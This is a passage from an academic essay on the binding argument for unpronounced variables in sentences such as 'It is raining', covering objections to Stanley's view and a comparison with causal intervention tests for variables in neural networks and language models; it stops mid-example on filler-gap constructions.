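Linguists had discussed bound readings without pronouns before Stanley. An important source is Partee's *Binding Implicit Variables in Quantified Contexts* (1989), which built on work by Jonathan Mitchell. Its main observation, as Carlson and Storto describe it in *Sherlock Holmes Was In No Danger*, is that many words with ordinary descriptive meanings behave as if they contained a pronoun. For example, a bar is local to some place or person, and an enemy is somebody's enemy. In "John visited a local bar", the situation or the earlier conversation determines whose neighbourhood is relevant. In "Every sports fan in the country was at a local bar", the neighbourhood can be different for each fan.

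One sentence may allow several such readings. *Indexicality and Deixis* gives the example "The Times had every reporter cover a local athlete." The athletes may be local to the newspaper, to each reporter, or to the people in the conversation. Condoravdi and Gawron explain in *The Context Dependency of Implicit Arguments* that pronouns have the same range of uses. They can refer to something in the surroundings or something mentioned earlier, or they can vary with a quantifier.

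Carlson and Storto reconstruct an argument from economy. A theory of meaning already needs variables and binding to deal with pronouns. If "local" has its own variable, the theory can explain all the word's readings without new machinery. The argument gets weaker the more hidden variables differ from pronouns, because every special rule for them adds machinery.

According to Stanley, Partee instead used these readings to argue that binding is not always represented in the language itself. The two linguistic positions share the same observations about "local" and "enemy" but differ over the Binding Assumption, so collecting more bound readings will not settle the matter. To support the assumption, linguists need evidence that hidden variables obey rules of sentence structure.

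### Readings that survive ellipsis

Stanley cites ellipsis as one source of such evidence. In "Ann called her mother, and Beth did too", the second clause leaves out its main verb and object. Hearers can take it to mean that Beth called Ann's mother (the strict reading) or her own mother (the sloppy reading). But if "her" refers to Ann in the first clause, the second can't mean that Beth called Carol's mother, even if Carol has just come up in the conversation.

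Linguists usually explain the two readings by what the missing phrase contains. If "her" refers to Ann, the missing phrase means "called Ann's mother". If "her" is a variable that the subject binds, the first clause attributes to Ann the property of being an $x$ who called $x$'s mother, and the second attributes the same property to Beth.

"Local" has a similar pair of readings. Suppose Ann lives in Leeds and Beth in York. "Ann went to a local bar, and Beth did too" can mean that both went to bars in Leeds, or that each went to a bar in her own city. We would expect the second, sloppy reading if "local" contains a variable that the subject can bind. Here the interpretation of the second clause depends on the structure of the first, whereas plain co-variation requires only that bars vary with people.

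Ellipsis also bears on step 4 of the binding argument, the claim that a sentence has the same variable when it stands alone. Stanley and Szabó consider a speaker who says "John failed exactly three Frenchmen" and then "In most classes John has taught, he has." Hearers naturally take this to mean that he failed exactly three Frenchmen from each of those classes. On standard theories of ellipsis, the missing phrase is either a copy of "failed exactly three Frenchmen" or an identical phrase that is not pronounced. If the missing phrase contains a variable for the class, the original must contain one too, although no quantifier in the original binds it.

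This example again begins with a phrase that could supply the restriction by itself. A better version would be "John failed a Frenchman. Whenever he teaches a class, he does." Rain can be tested similarly with "It rained last night. Every time John lights a cigarette, it does." If the second sentence can be about rain wherever John is, and the missing "rain" must match the first sentence, then the first sentence also has a variable. This conclusion still depends on a theory of ellipsis in which the missing words have grammatical structure, and some linguists reject such theories.

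### Weak crossover

Weak crossover is a restriction on where a quantifier must be in a sentence to bind a pronoun. "Who admires his boss?" can mean "Which person admires his own boss?", but "Who does his boss admire?" can't easily mean "Which person is admired by his own boss?" In the second question, "his" sounds like it refers to some man already under discussion.

Linguists explain the difference by where "who" starts out. In the first question, "who" is the subject of "admires" and "his" is inside the object. In the second, "who" starts as the object and then moves to the front, while "his" is inside the subject. A subject c-commands the object, which means roughly that the object lies inside the part of the sentence that the subject combines with. The object does not c-command the subject. According to the weak crossover principle, a quantifier can bind a pronoun only if it c-commands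 the pronoun from its starting position.

Carlson and Storto report that Partee found a similar contrast with "local". The following sentences are slightly shortened versions of their examples.

| Sentence | Can the union vary with the professor? |
|---|---|
| Every untenured professor received a letter from the leader of the local union. | yes |
| The leader of the local union sent a letter to every untenured professor. | no |

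Both sentences could describe the same letters, and in both it would make sense for each professor to hear from a nearby union. The difference is that "every untenured professor" is the subject of one sentence and comes after the verb in the other, where it does not c-command "local". If "local" contains a variable, the principle that already governs "his" explains the missing reading.

Luisa Martí extended the test to quantifier domains. In her example, some business professors each deal with several representatives of various companies. One of the professors asks, "Who admires every representative from Kodak?" This can mean "Which professor admires every Kodak representative he or she deals with?" But "Who does every representative from Kodak admire?" can't mean "Which professor is admired by every Kodak representative he or she deals with?" The set of representatives can vary with the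 professor only where a pronoun's reference could also vary with the professor.

This evidence is the hardest so far to explain by general reasoning alone. Elbourne notes that most pragmatic accounts place no grammatical limits on what hearers may add, so they struggle to explain why a sensible reading is missing. A hearer who can supply "near each professor" in the first sentence about the union should also be able to supply it in the second. But the contrasts are not sharp enough for this argument. Partee already noticed that crossover effects are milder with words like "local" than with pronouns, and there are apparent exceptions.

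### Three strengths of the argument

Zeman takes from Stanley three interpretations of the binding argument, which ask different things of the evidence.

On one interpretation, the argument is about grammaticality. A quantifier with nothing to bind would make a sentence ungrammatical, and "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains" is grammatical, so it must contain a variable for "every time" to bind. This would establish a variable without any judgement about where it rains. Its defenders would also have to posit a variable in every grammatical sentence of this form, however little the quantifier affects the rest. Stanley says he never intended this version and knows of nobody who has defended it in print.

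A second interpretation starts from the bound reading itself. Such readings result from a grammatical process, so their presence is evidence of grammatical structure. This version relies on the Binding Assumption, and the results from ellipsis and weak crossover support it by suggesting that the process is grammatical.

The weakest interpretation of the argument is an inference to the best explanation. A variable explains the bound reading, and no other satisfactory explanation is available. Someone can accept this argument without believing that all semantic binding is syntactic, but must then compare the variable with each of the other possible explanations.

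Stanley's discussion of the word "old" illustrates such a comparison. An old mouse is younger than an old tortoise, so "old" always requires a comparison class. A rule might take that class from the context, just as the rule for rain takes the place from the context. But in "Most species have members that are old", the class changes from species to species. A defender of the rule could reply that "old" means old for a thing's own species, which gives the right reading without a variable in the sentence.

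Stanley then turns to "Every sports team has a member who is old." The revised rule takes "old" to mean old for the sport the person plays, but some people play more than one. Changing it to "old for some sport that the person plays" leads to a different mistake. Suppose Bob belongs to a gymnastics team, a chess club and a baseball team. He is old for a gymnast but not for a chess player or a baseball player, and nobody else on the three teams is old for their sport.

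| Team | Member old for some sport he plays? | Member old for this team's sport? |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics | yes, Bob | yes, Bob |
| Chess | yes, Bob | no |
| Baseball | yes, Bob | no |

The rule makes the sentence true because every team includes Bob. But speakers judge it false, because the chess club has no member who is old for a chess player. A variable for the comparison class gives the right answer, since its value can change with the team as well as the person.

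This rules out only three rules for one adjective, and a more ingenious rule might do better. For rain, Zeman describes five ways to explain the bound reading without a variable for places, and argues that defenders of the variable have not shown that all five are worse. In four of them, the quantifier ranges over something larger than a place, such as an event, a situation or a context. In some of these, as in one of Stanley's own proposals, the sentence still contains an unpronounced variable, but its values are events or situations. At a minimum, then, showing that "It is raining" contains a variable for places requires ruling out other hidden variables as well as pragmatic additions.

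## Does the binding test find variables where there are none?

The binding test puts a sentence such as "It is raining" under a quantifier and checks whether part of its interpretation varies with the quantifier's instances. If sentences that plainly contain no variable also pass, then passing is poor evidence that "It is raining" contains one.

### Arithmetic in different places

In *Indexicality, Binding, Anaphora and A Priori Truth*, Cappelen and Lepore imagine a confused anthropologist, Sally, who wants to know whether mathematical truths hold everywhere. She reports, "Everywhere I go, 2+2=4." By the reasoning that gave "it rains" a variable for place, her sentence means that for every place $x$ that Sally visits, 2+2=4 at $x$, so "2+2=4" must contain an unpronounced variable for place. Cappelen and Lepore find that absurd and reject the argument. They add that nobody who says "2+2=4"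 has a place in mind, so it is unclear what would give the variable its value.

One variable would not be enough, either, because "No matter where Sally goes, no matter when she goes there, 2+2=4" would require another for the time. Verbs of action once raised a similar problem. Hidden positions in "kiss" for a place and a time would explain why "Mary kissed John in the park after midnight" implies "Mary kissed John", but adding "behind his left ear" would require a third position, and so on. Donald Davidson's solution was to posit a single event, a kissing of John by Mary, that was in the park and was after midnight.

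Cappelen and Lepore sketch a similar treatment of "In every class, many students failed". They analyze it as saying that, for every class, there are many people for whom there was an event of their failing in that class. This formula has a variable for events but none for the range of "many students". The sketch does not extend well to "In every class, most students failed", which would then mean that, for each class, most students anywhere failed in that class.

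Stanley, in *Semantics in Context*, replies that Sally's sentence is grammatical even though "2+2=4" contains nothing for the quantifier to bind. This refutes only the claim that a quantifier with nothing to bind makes a sentence ungrammatical, a claim Stanley does not defend. The other versions of the binding argument start from a bound reading, and Stanley denies that Sally's sentence has one. It is unclear what it would mean for 2+2 to equal 4 at a place, and Sally's confusion cannot give the sentence a reading.

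Zeman doubts that the objection was ever essentially about grammaticality, but reports a similar reply from Jonathan Cohen and Samuel Rickless. They say that the quantifier systematically affects how we interpret the embedded sentence in the rain example, but not in the arithmetical one. This reply holds. If John smokes in Manhattan, Boston and Hamburg, the truth of "it rains" depends on the weather in a different place each time. "2+2=4" has the same truth condition wherever Sally goes, so nothing in it co-varies with the quantifier. But the test now depends on a judgement that a reading is bound, and we need a separate way to check that judgement.

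### Mushrooms and broccoli

Recanati offers a harder case: "John is anorexic, but whenever his father cooks mushrooms, he eats." We understand that John eats the mushrooms, so the food seems to vary with the father's cooking. Yet both sides agree that "eats" without an object has no hidden variable for the food.

Stanley answers with a test from Luisa Martí, based on what a listener could sensibly deny. A listener can respond to "Whenever John lights a cigarette, it rains" with "No it doesn't, though it rains somewhere else," but can't respond to "Whenever John's father cooks mushrooms, John eats" with "No he doesn't, he eats broccoli." The sentence about eating is therefore true as long as John eats something. We assume he eats the mushrooms, since people generally eat what is cooked for them.

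The contrast also appears without a quantifier. If a speaker points at a plate that held mushrooms and says, "John ate", a listener can't sensibly reply, "No he didn't, he ate broccoli." But if someone in New York says on the phone, "It's raining", a listener in Ithaca who can see New York's clear sky on television can reply, "No it isn't, but it's raining here."

Martí's test is useful because its result can be evidence against a variable. The test shows that the sentence's truth depends on where it rains, but it would give the same result if hearers added the place in thought.

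### An extra position for "rain"

Recanati's other objection grants that the larger sentence contains a variable and denies that "It is raining" does. On this account, the variable comes from the adverbial phrase. "In Paris" is optional, and adding it to "rain" makes a new predicate that takes a place. Recanati calls an operation of this kind a variadic function, because it varies the number of arguments a predicate takes. Leaving times aside, and writing $V$ for the operation, Zeman gives formulas along these lines:

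- "It is raining": $\text{rain}$
- "It is raining in Paris": $V_{\text{place: Paris}}(\text{rain})$, which equals $\text{rain\_in}(\text{Paris})$
- "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains": $\forall l\,(\text{John lights a cigarette in } l \rightarrow V_{\text{place: }l}(\text{rain}))$, which equals $\forall l\,(\text{John lights a cigarette in } l \rightarrow \text{rain\_in}(l))$

In the third formula, $l$ takes the values Manhattan, Boston and Hamburg in turn, which gives the natural reading. The first formula has no $l$. Both "in Paris" and "every time John lights a cigarette" add a position, which the first phrase fills and the second binds.

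The binding argument infers that "It is raining" contains a variable because the larger sentence does, assuming that the part about rain has the same logical form in both. As Zeman points out, Recanati's account is compatible with this assumption. On that account, the word "rain" contributes the same thing in both sentences and the variable belongs to what surrounds it, so it does not follow that "It is raining" contains a variable.

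The account also weakens the evidence from ellipsis. "It rained last night. Every time John lights a cigarette, it does" seemed to show that the first sentence has a variable, because the missing "rain" must match that sentence. If the adverbial phrase supplies the variable, the missing word can be "rain" without a variable. The account is less natural for "Every student answered every question", which has no adverbial phrase to add a position for the student.

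The operation that adds a location to "rain" also needs limits. Martí's test suggests that "whenever his father cooks mushrooms" does not add a food to "eats", though we might expect it to if "every time John lights a cigarette" can add a location to "rain". Recanati holds that an optional pragmatic process supplies the operation, and many critics find such processes too unconstrained. To address this, Zeman makes the operation part of the larger sentence's logical form, which still leaves "It is raining" without a variable. Zouhar, in *What Is Wrong with Unarticulated Constituents?*, argues that variadic functions are unnecessary.

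Recanati also has an argument that uses only the simple sentence "It's raining", which Martí (2006) quotes in *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited*. Recanati imagines that rain has become extremely rare and that detectors all over a territory are connected to a single bell. After weeks of drought the bell rings, and a weatherman in the next room, who can't see which detector set it off, shouts "It's raining!" Recanati concludes that the sentence can express a complete thought that isn't about any particular place, so the place is an optional addition.

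Stanley replies in *Language in Context* that the relevant place may be the whole territory. Even if no place is relevant, the sentence could still contain a variable. "I shot a lion" can be about this morning, or mean only that the speaker shot a lion at some time. According to Stanley, most linguists still posit a variable for the time, which an unpronounced "at some time" can bind. "It's raining" could likewise contain an unpronounced "somewhere". This reply is consistent, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because uses of "It's raining" can then hardly count against the variable. If we understand a particular place, the variable is free, and if we don't, a second hidden element binds it.

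### Two quantifiers and one hidden position

Stanley and Szabó's theory gives each noun a function $f$ and a single individual $i$. The linguist Richard Breheny argued that some sentences need more than one individual. In his example, every student felt lucky and "thought no examiner would notice every mistake." Breheny takes "every mistake" to mean every mistake on a paper that the student wrote and the examiner is marking, so its range depends on both the student and the examiner.

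Stanley answers that "examiner" already has a variable, since an examiner is always somebody's examiner. The sentence can therefore mean that no examiner of that student would notice every mistake on that student's exam, and "mistake" needs to depend only on the student. Stanley disputes the data for another of Breheny's sentences, "Every paranoid artist thinks no dealer will stop at selling every forged painting". The people Stanley asked could understand "every forged painting" as every forged painting in the dealer's collection, but not as every forgery of that artist's work in the dealer's collection, which is what we would expect if the phrase had only one variable.

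The linguist Pauline Jacobson proposed a harder example, which Stanley retells with some changes in *Language in Context*. At a party, each linguist pours a poisoned drink for one philosopher and a harmless drink for one psychologist. In the sentence "No linguist told any philosopher that the drink was poisoned," "the drink" means the one that this linguist poured for this philosopher. Stanley replies that one variable is still enough, because context can supply a function from each linguist to the drink poured for the philosopher assigned to that linguist.

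This reply relies on the one-to-one assignment. Suppose instead that two linguists, Lee and Mia, each pour a drink for both Pat and Quinn.

| | Pat | Quinn |
|---|---|---|
| Lee pours | drink 1 | drink 2 |
| Mia pours | drink 3 | drink 4 |

Two drinks correspond to Lee and two to Pat, so "the drink" can't be a function of the linguist alone or of the philosopher alone. It depends on the pair. *Seminar on Context-Sensitivity* gives a more ordinary example, which begins "Every doting grandparent told each granddaughter that a present would arrive". A grandparent can have several granddaughters and a granddaughter several grandparents, so the present also depends on both people.

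The handout describes a fallback position for Stanley, in which the variables for individuals are adjuncts rather than arguments. An argument is something a word requires, as "devour" requires an object, while an adjunct is optional, like "in the park". A noun could then have as many variables as a reading needs, and each sentence would have infinitely many possible logical forms.

That accounts for the grandparents example, but the handout asks why anyone would then posit a variable in a sentence where nothing binds it. If variables are optional, "Every bottle is empty" can do without one, and something else has to explain how context restricts which bottles are meant. The fallback therefore gives up the inference from a variable in the larger sentence to a variable in the simple one, and on that point it comes close to Recanati's view.

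### Binding without variables

Linguists who work on variable-free semantics explain even "Every boy loves his mother" without a variable. Stanley discusses Jacobson's 1999 version, in which a pronoun means the identity function and a pronoun inside a verb's object changes the meaning of the verb.

1. "His" returns whatever it receives: $\text{his}(a) = a$.
2. "Mother" takes a person to that person's mother. Composing the two functions gives the meaning of "his mother": $(\text{mother} \circ \text{his})(a) = \text{mother}(a)$.
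3. "Loves" ordinarily takes the person loved and then the person who loves, so $\text{loves}(b)(a)$ is true if $a$ loves $b$. A rule, $z$, lets it take a function $f$ in place of the person loved: $z(\text{loves})(f)(a) = \text{loves}(f(a))(a)$.
4. Applying the changed verb to "his mother" gives $z(\text{loves})(\text{mother} \circ \text{his})(a) = \text{loves}(\text{mother}(a))(a)$. This is the property of loving one's own mother.
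5. "Every boy" checks that each boy has this property.

When the boys are Tom, whose mother is Ann, and Bill, whose mother is Carol, the sentence is true if Tom loves Ann and Bill loves Carol. The letters $a$, $b$ and $f$ only help us describe the functions and are not parts of the sentence. None of the steps assigns a value to a variable in the sentence.

On this approach, a sentence that seems to have a free variable expresses a function that still needs an argument. "John talked to an enemy" gives a proposition only once we specify whose enemy. "It rains" could similarly express a function from places to propositions. Context would supply a place when the sentence stands alone, and a quantifier could range over several places.

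Variable-free semantics therefore undermines the inference from a bound reading to an unpronounced item in the sentence. Stanley argues that variable-free semantics does not help those who say that hearers add the place by general reasoning, and this seems right. The meaning of "rain" would still make the grammar require a place, even though no variable would represent it.

The philosopher Peter Pagin also does without a variable in the sentence. On his account, "every time John lights a cigarette" ranges over contexts that may differ from the speaker's in time and place. Stanley objects with "Whenever wind blows through a mountain pass, it starts to rain." A windy, dry pass with nobody in it makes this sentence false, but it would not count against the sentence on Pagin's account, because every context has a speaker who is present at its time and place. Zeman describes a related proposal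 by Peter Lasersohn, in which the quantifier directly changes the place at which we evaluate a sentence. That seems to avoid the problem, since the place need not belong to any speaker's context.

### Does syntax have such variables?

The philosopher John Collins argues that syntax contains no items of the kind the binding argument requires. In logic, the same variable can be free in one formula and bound in a larger one, and the hidden variable in "It is raining" would have to work the same way. Syntacticians do posit unpronounced items, but none of the ones Collins examines can be free in one sentence and bound in another. In "Who does Mary love?", "who" has moved from its original position after "love" and left a silent element there. That element exists only because "who" moved, so it is always bound. In "Sam tried to win", the silent subject of "win" has to refer to Sam. In "Smoking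 is antisocial", the silent subject of "smoking" stands for people in general, and a quantifier can't bind it. "Everyone thinks that smoking is a bad habit" does not mean that each person disapproves of their own smoking.

One reply is that some languages have silent pronouns. An Italian speaker can leave out the subject of a verb, and the missing "he" or "she" can refer to someone in particular or vary with a quantifier. Stanley cites such languages to show that positing unpronounced pronouns is not radical. Collins could answer that even a spoken "he" is not a variable in the logician's sense. When a speaker points at Bill and says "he", the word refers to Bill, whereas a free variable refers to nobody in particular. If so, the hypothesis about rain should be that the sentence contains a silent counterpart of "there". The evidence from ellipsis and weak crossover would bear on that hypothesis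 in the same way.

Cappelen and Lepore test for such a silent pronoun and do not find one. A pronoun can normally refer back to whatever an earlier pronoun picked out. But "Many students failed, and it is a big domain" makes no sense, although "Many students in this domain failed, and it is a big domain" does. Stanley replies that the test is too strict. If Bill says "John talked to an enemy", meaning an enemy of Bill's, nobody can continue with "He has many enemies" and use the hidden element to make "he" mean Bill. The test would therefore also rule out a variable in "enemy", which Stanley considers much less controversial. Critics who doubt all hidden variables can accept that result.

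Zeman reports that Francesco Pupa and Erika Troseth challenge the link between meaning and syntax more directly. They describe restricted quantifiers that are bound in meaning even though the syntax does not allow that binding, for example because an expression cannot move to the required position. They expect the same of weather verbs but give no evidence for it.

### Elbourne's cats

Elbourne questions whether the binding argument defeats the pragmatic account. Stanley argued that if hearers could freely add material in thought, "Everyone likes Sally" could mean that everyone likes Sally and his own mother, which it can't. Elbourne suggests that once a sentence expresses a complete thought, hearers can clarify who or what it is about but can't add further arguments, which would rule out this reading. He admits that this rule is rather ad hoc but knows of no counterexample.

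Elbourne then offers a different binding argument, using these two sentences:

- "John fed no cat of Mary's before the cat of Mary's was bathed."
- "John fed no cat of Mary's before Mary's cat was bathed."

Most speakers can read the first sentence as saying that none of Mary's cats got fed before its own bath, but no one can read the second that way. The pragmatic account wrongly predicts that a hearer who can understand "cat" as "that very cat" in the first sentence can do the same in the second. The suggested rule does not help, because the addition is the same in both sentences.

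Stanley and Szabó's theory has the same problem because it attaches the hidden variables to the noun, and both phrases contain "cat". Von Fintel's theory does better because it attaches them to words such as "the". Elbourne proposes that "the" has a position for a variable that the quantifier can bind, while in "Mary's cat" Mary already fills that position.

This is good evidence that particular words limit what hearers can add, but weaker evidence that the limit belongs to syntax. Elbourne notes that hearers might translate "the" into a mental representation that has an open position and "Mary's" into one that doesn't, and he sees no disadvantage in that theory.

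In a later paper on weather predicates, Elbourne argues that the implicit content of "It is raining" is "the location occupied by $x$", where $x$ can refer to something or be bound. In the sentence about cigarettes, $x$ could be John, and the place would change as John travels. There would then be a variable, but it would range over things that occupy places, not the places themselves.

### The objections and the three versions of the argument

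The binding argument can rest on grammaticality, on the claim that bound readings have a syntactic source, or on an inference to the best explanation.

| Objection | Version affected |
|---|---|
| "Everywhere I go, 2+2=4" | Refutes the version based on grammaticality. The other two survive, because the sentence has no bound reading. |
| Added argument places | Blocks the step to "It is raining" in all three, and gives the third a rival explanation. |
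| Multiple binding | Counts against a fixed number of variables in the second and third. Making them optional saves the larger sentences but not the step to the simple ones. |
| Variable-free semantics | Denies the second version's link between binding and syntax, and gives the third a rival. |
| Collins's doubts about syntax | Mainly affect the second, and make a hidden variable a more costly explanation in the third. |
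| Elbourne's criticisms | Affect the third. Stanley's examples do not exclude pragmatic additions, but the sentences about Mary's cats make unrestricted additions implausible. |

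## How alike are the tests for networks and for sentences?

Some objections to the binding argument resemble objections raised in the dispute over networks. Cappelen and Lepore objected that the binding test would find a variable for place in "2+2=4". Sutter and colleagues proved that, with a flexible enough alignment map, transplants can support almost any hypothesis about a network's variables. No published work seems to compare the two tests in full, but both literatures suggest the following comparison between the count in a network and the place in "It is raining".

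| | Count in a network | Place in "It is raining" |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers vary | The input, then part of the hidden state | The context, then the surrounding words, such as a quantifier |
| What changes with it | The activations, then the output | The interpretation that speakers report |
| What independently constrains the hypothesis | The network's layers and connections, and programs that could do the task | The words of the sentence, and a theory of syntax based on many other sentences |
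| How to explain the evidence without the variable | The network recomputes the total at each step, or the component follows the count without affecting the output | Hearers add the place in thought, the adverbial phrase adds a position for it, or the grammar binds without variables |
| Whether anyone can set the variable directly | Yes, if it lies along known directions | No |

### Changing the input and changing the context

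A neuron that rises with each D is more like the simple sentence "It is raining" than like a place that changes with each of John's cigarettes. The sentence is about Palo Alto when somebody says it there and about Hamburg when somebody says it in Hamburg. A linguist who notices this is comparing separate utterances, much as a network researcher compares separate inputs. Linguists on both sides of the dispute agree that this dependence on context is not enough evidence of a variable, just as co-variation with the input is not enough in a network.

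The binding argument goes further because the place varies within a single utterance while the context stays the same, so a change in context can't explain the variation. An interchange intervention similarly keeps the input the same, so a change in input can't explain a change in the output.

Each test depends on a further premise. A bound reading implies a variable in logical form only if binding in meaning requires binding in syntax. For a successful transplant to imply that the network uses a variable, the structure must not have come from the alignment map. Zeman presents the binding argument as a schema with blanks for the sentence and the thing that varies, and philosophers have filled the second blank with many things besides places, including standards of personal taste. The test for networks is just as easy to reuse with a new component and a new property. It is therefore important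 to know which variables each test would fail to find.

Recanati's objection to the binding argument also has a partial counterpart for networks. On Recanati's account, "every time John lights a cigarette" adds a position for a place that "It is raining" lacks by itself. An alignment map can likewise add a variable that the network lacks. But the adverbial phrase is part of the larger sentence, which therefore contains the variable, whereas the researcher supplies the map, which need not correspond to anything in the network.

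### What would a quantifier be in a network?

The counterpart of a quantifier in a network would have to control a value within a single run. One candidate is the transformer that Wu and colleagues trained to follow chains of assignments such as b = 8, q = b, z = q. The table compares this transformer with the sentence "Every boy loves his mother".

| "Every boy loves his mother" | The assignment-chain transformer |
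|---|---|
| The value of "his" depends on "every boy". | Similar. The value of z depends on the number at the start of its chain. |
| The dependence follows the structure of the sentence. | Mostly similar. The network follows the right chain among distractors, but often uses a shortcut when the answer is on the first line. |
| "His" takes a different value for each boy. | No counterpart. Each name has one value in a given program. |
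| "Every" combines the results for all the boys. | No counterpart. The network gives the value of one name. |
| "Every boy" controls only pronouns in its scope. | No counterpart. An assignment holds until the end of the program. |

The value of z varies only because the researchers change the program or the network's state between runs, whereas in the sentence the quantifier itself ranges over the boys. The chain is more like "Ann said that she had hurt herself", where "she" and "herself" both refer back to "Ann". Wu and colleagues also suggest that the network tracks only what it needs to answer the question, not the value of every name in the program. Their experiment is good evidence of name-value binding, but it does not test quantifier binding.

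A closer counterpart would apply one condition to several values in the same run. A transformer could do this, since each layer applies the same function at every position in the text, and attention can combine the results. Suppose a language model reads that John smoked in Manhattan, Boston and Hamburg, and that it rained in Manhattan and Boston but not in Hamburg or Palo Alto. It should judge "Every time John lit a cigarette, it rained" to be false. The answer should change to true if a researcher transplants a state that makes Hamburg rainy, but not if the state makes Palo Alto rainy instead.

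Even this result would not establish a bound variable, because the model might check three unrelated conditions, one for each city, and join them with "and". The researcher would also have to show that the same component handles all three cities, perhaps by disabling it and finding that the model then makes errors about each one. The evidence would be stronger if the component also worked for cities that the researcher had not used to find it.

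*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) discusses sentences such as "A child climbed every tree". English speakers generally prefer the reading on which one child climbed all the trees, but the sentence can also mean that a different child climbed each tree. If a language model interprets the sentence the second way, we have the kind of evidence about the model that linguists have about people. We would still need to intervene on the model to find out whether some part of it takes a new value for each tree.

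### One cause for many abilities

Philosophers encountered the difference between one shared condition and several separate ones when they asked what speakers know about their language. In 1970, W. V. Quine asked how we could tell which of several sets of rules guides a speaker if all of them fit the speaker's behaviour.

Gareth Evans approached the question by imagining a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. Every sentence with the name "a" is about John, for instance, and every sentence with the predicate "F" is about being bald, so "Fa" means that John is bald. One theory of the language lists the meanings of all 100 sentences separately. Another has a rule for each of the 20 names and predicates, and one more rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to the same sentences.

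On Evans's account, a speaker has the structure that the shorter theory describes if one state explains the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences that contain "a", another explains the ten that contain "F", and so on. If the state for "a" changed so that the speaker took "a" to refer to Harry, all ten sentences containing "a" would change meaning for the speaker. If the speaker had instead learned the 100 sentences separately, a change to one need not affect the others.

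Martin Davies developed this idea in 1990 into an account of tacit knowledge, which covers rules that guide a system's behaviour although the system does not state them anywhere. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, contrasts this with merely behaving as a rule describes. A network that tells cats from dogs might fit a rule about ears and another about pupils equally well. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

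- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs represent something.
- **Causal systematicity:** if several transitions from input to output share a pattern in their meaning, one component of the system takes part in all of them. Davies calls this component a causal common factor.
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs that belong to the pattern share a property that brings this component into play. "Syntactic" refers here to the internal form of the inputs and not to grammar.

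Budding's example is a network that answers "Paris" whenever a sentence asks where the Eiffel Tower is. If a common factor produces all these answers, changing that factor should change them all. If the network has memorised each sentence separately, changing one answer should leave the others unchanged.

An interchange intervention is a good test for a common factor, but showing that there is a variable takes more evidence. In Evans's language, the state for "a" is a common factor in ten sentences. A variable would be a position that the state for any of the ten names could occupy while the rest of the process stayed the same. Similarly, a state that means "five Rs left" might explain what a counting network does after many different sequences, but the evidence for the variable Count is that states for other numbers can replace that state and have the corresponding effects.

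Evans's idea also clarifies what weak crossover is evidence for. Pronouns and words such as "local" lose their bound readings in similar positions, which suggests that one ability underlies both. But the effect is milder with "local", so the two may share only part of their cause.

### Davies's doubt about neural networks

Davies did not think networks with distributed representations could fully meet his conditions. The phrases "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" both contain "coffee", but the word produces somewhat different patterns of activation in the two contexts. If the inputs about coffee share no pattern, nothing in them ensures that the same component handles them all. The network then does not meet the condition of syntactic structure, so it is not causally systematic. Davies concluded that descriptions of such networks in terms of tacit knowledge are only approximately true.

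Budding replies that requiring syntactic structure is too strict for language models. Budding proposes instead that inputs with similar meanings need only be close together in activation space, so that the network can process them in the same way. Language models meet this weaker condition, Budding argues, because their first layer, the embedding layer, gives similar words similar vectors.

Closeness between vectors does not seem to be enough on its own. "Eiffel Tower" and "Brandenburg Gate" may have similar vectors because both are famous landmarks, but the network has to connect them with different cities. Budding's case therefore depends mainly on a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the weights in one layer of a language model to change a single fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model usually also gave the new answer to paraphrases of the original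 question, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. That is roughly what we would expect if the edit had changed a common factor.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network could work about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact. A successful edit shows that a layer can control a family of answers, but not that the layer produced those answers before the edit. Budding accepts that the original fact may be spread over several layers.

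Work on distributed representations suggests another reply to Davies, one that keeps the original condition. Two activation patterns can differ overall but have the same value along one direction. For example, if "coffee" produces the activations (3, 1) in one phrase and (3, −2) in another, the first coordinate is the same in both. Distributed alignment search looks for such directions even when they don't line up with single neurons.

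The agreement may be only rough in real networks, since Yang and colleagues found that a concept's direction can differ between contexts. Davies's phrase "approximately true" may therefore be right about many networks. Grant and colleagues similarly consider their counting programs useful but incomplete descriptions of the networks. An approximate common factor is still very different from a memorised list, because changing one entry in a list would not affect the answers to paraphrases.

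### Judgements and interventions

The clearest difference between the two fields is that network researchers can overwrite the supposed variable, while linguists have to find sentences where the competing explanations predict different judgements.

But a network may undo a change to its hidden state. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports attempts to replace a model's answer by changing this state in models that pass it through the same layers several times. In one model, Ouro, a change maintained from the second pass through the fourth and last succeeded in 38% of trials. A change made only during the second pass succeeded in 21%. In the failed trials, the inserted answer's median rank among the possible outputs fell from 7 after the second pass to 44 by the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. The later passes had partly recomputed the original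 answer from the text. A change made only during the last pass succeeded in 25% of trials. No later pass could undo it, but the original answer was already well established.

A transplant can therefore fail even if it changes the right component, just as it can when the network has two copies of a variable. Repeating the change at every later step helps identify such cases, but it also makes the intervention less like the network's normal operation, because it prevents the network from doing something it would ordinarily do.

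### Known words and unknown parts

Linguists have their own advantage, because they know the words in a sentence and have a theory of how those words combine. That theory included c-command, for example, before anyone applied it to "local". C-command predicts which sentence about professors and their unions should lack a bound reading, and the prediction could have been wrong. A network's design specifies its layers and connections, but not which directions in a hidden state belong together or what they represent. Network researchers usually choose both the variable and the map that locates it.

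Linguistic theory can supply some of the missing constraints when the network is a language model. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that interpretability researchers need linguistic concepts and would otherwise have to reinvent them. They propose using language models to generate hypotheses about how people represent language, but do not think the models can replace linguistic theories.

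*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) comes closest to combining the two kinds of test. In "I wonder what the lion ate", readers understand "what" as the object of "ate", although nothing follows the verb. Linguists call "what" a filler and the empty position after "ate" a gap, and many theories place an unpronounced element there. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" also has a gap after "ate". Many theories therefore predict that the two constructions share some structure, even though they look quite different.

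The researchers built pairs of sentence openings such as these:

- "I wonder who the man liked" can end there, because "who" is the object of "liked".
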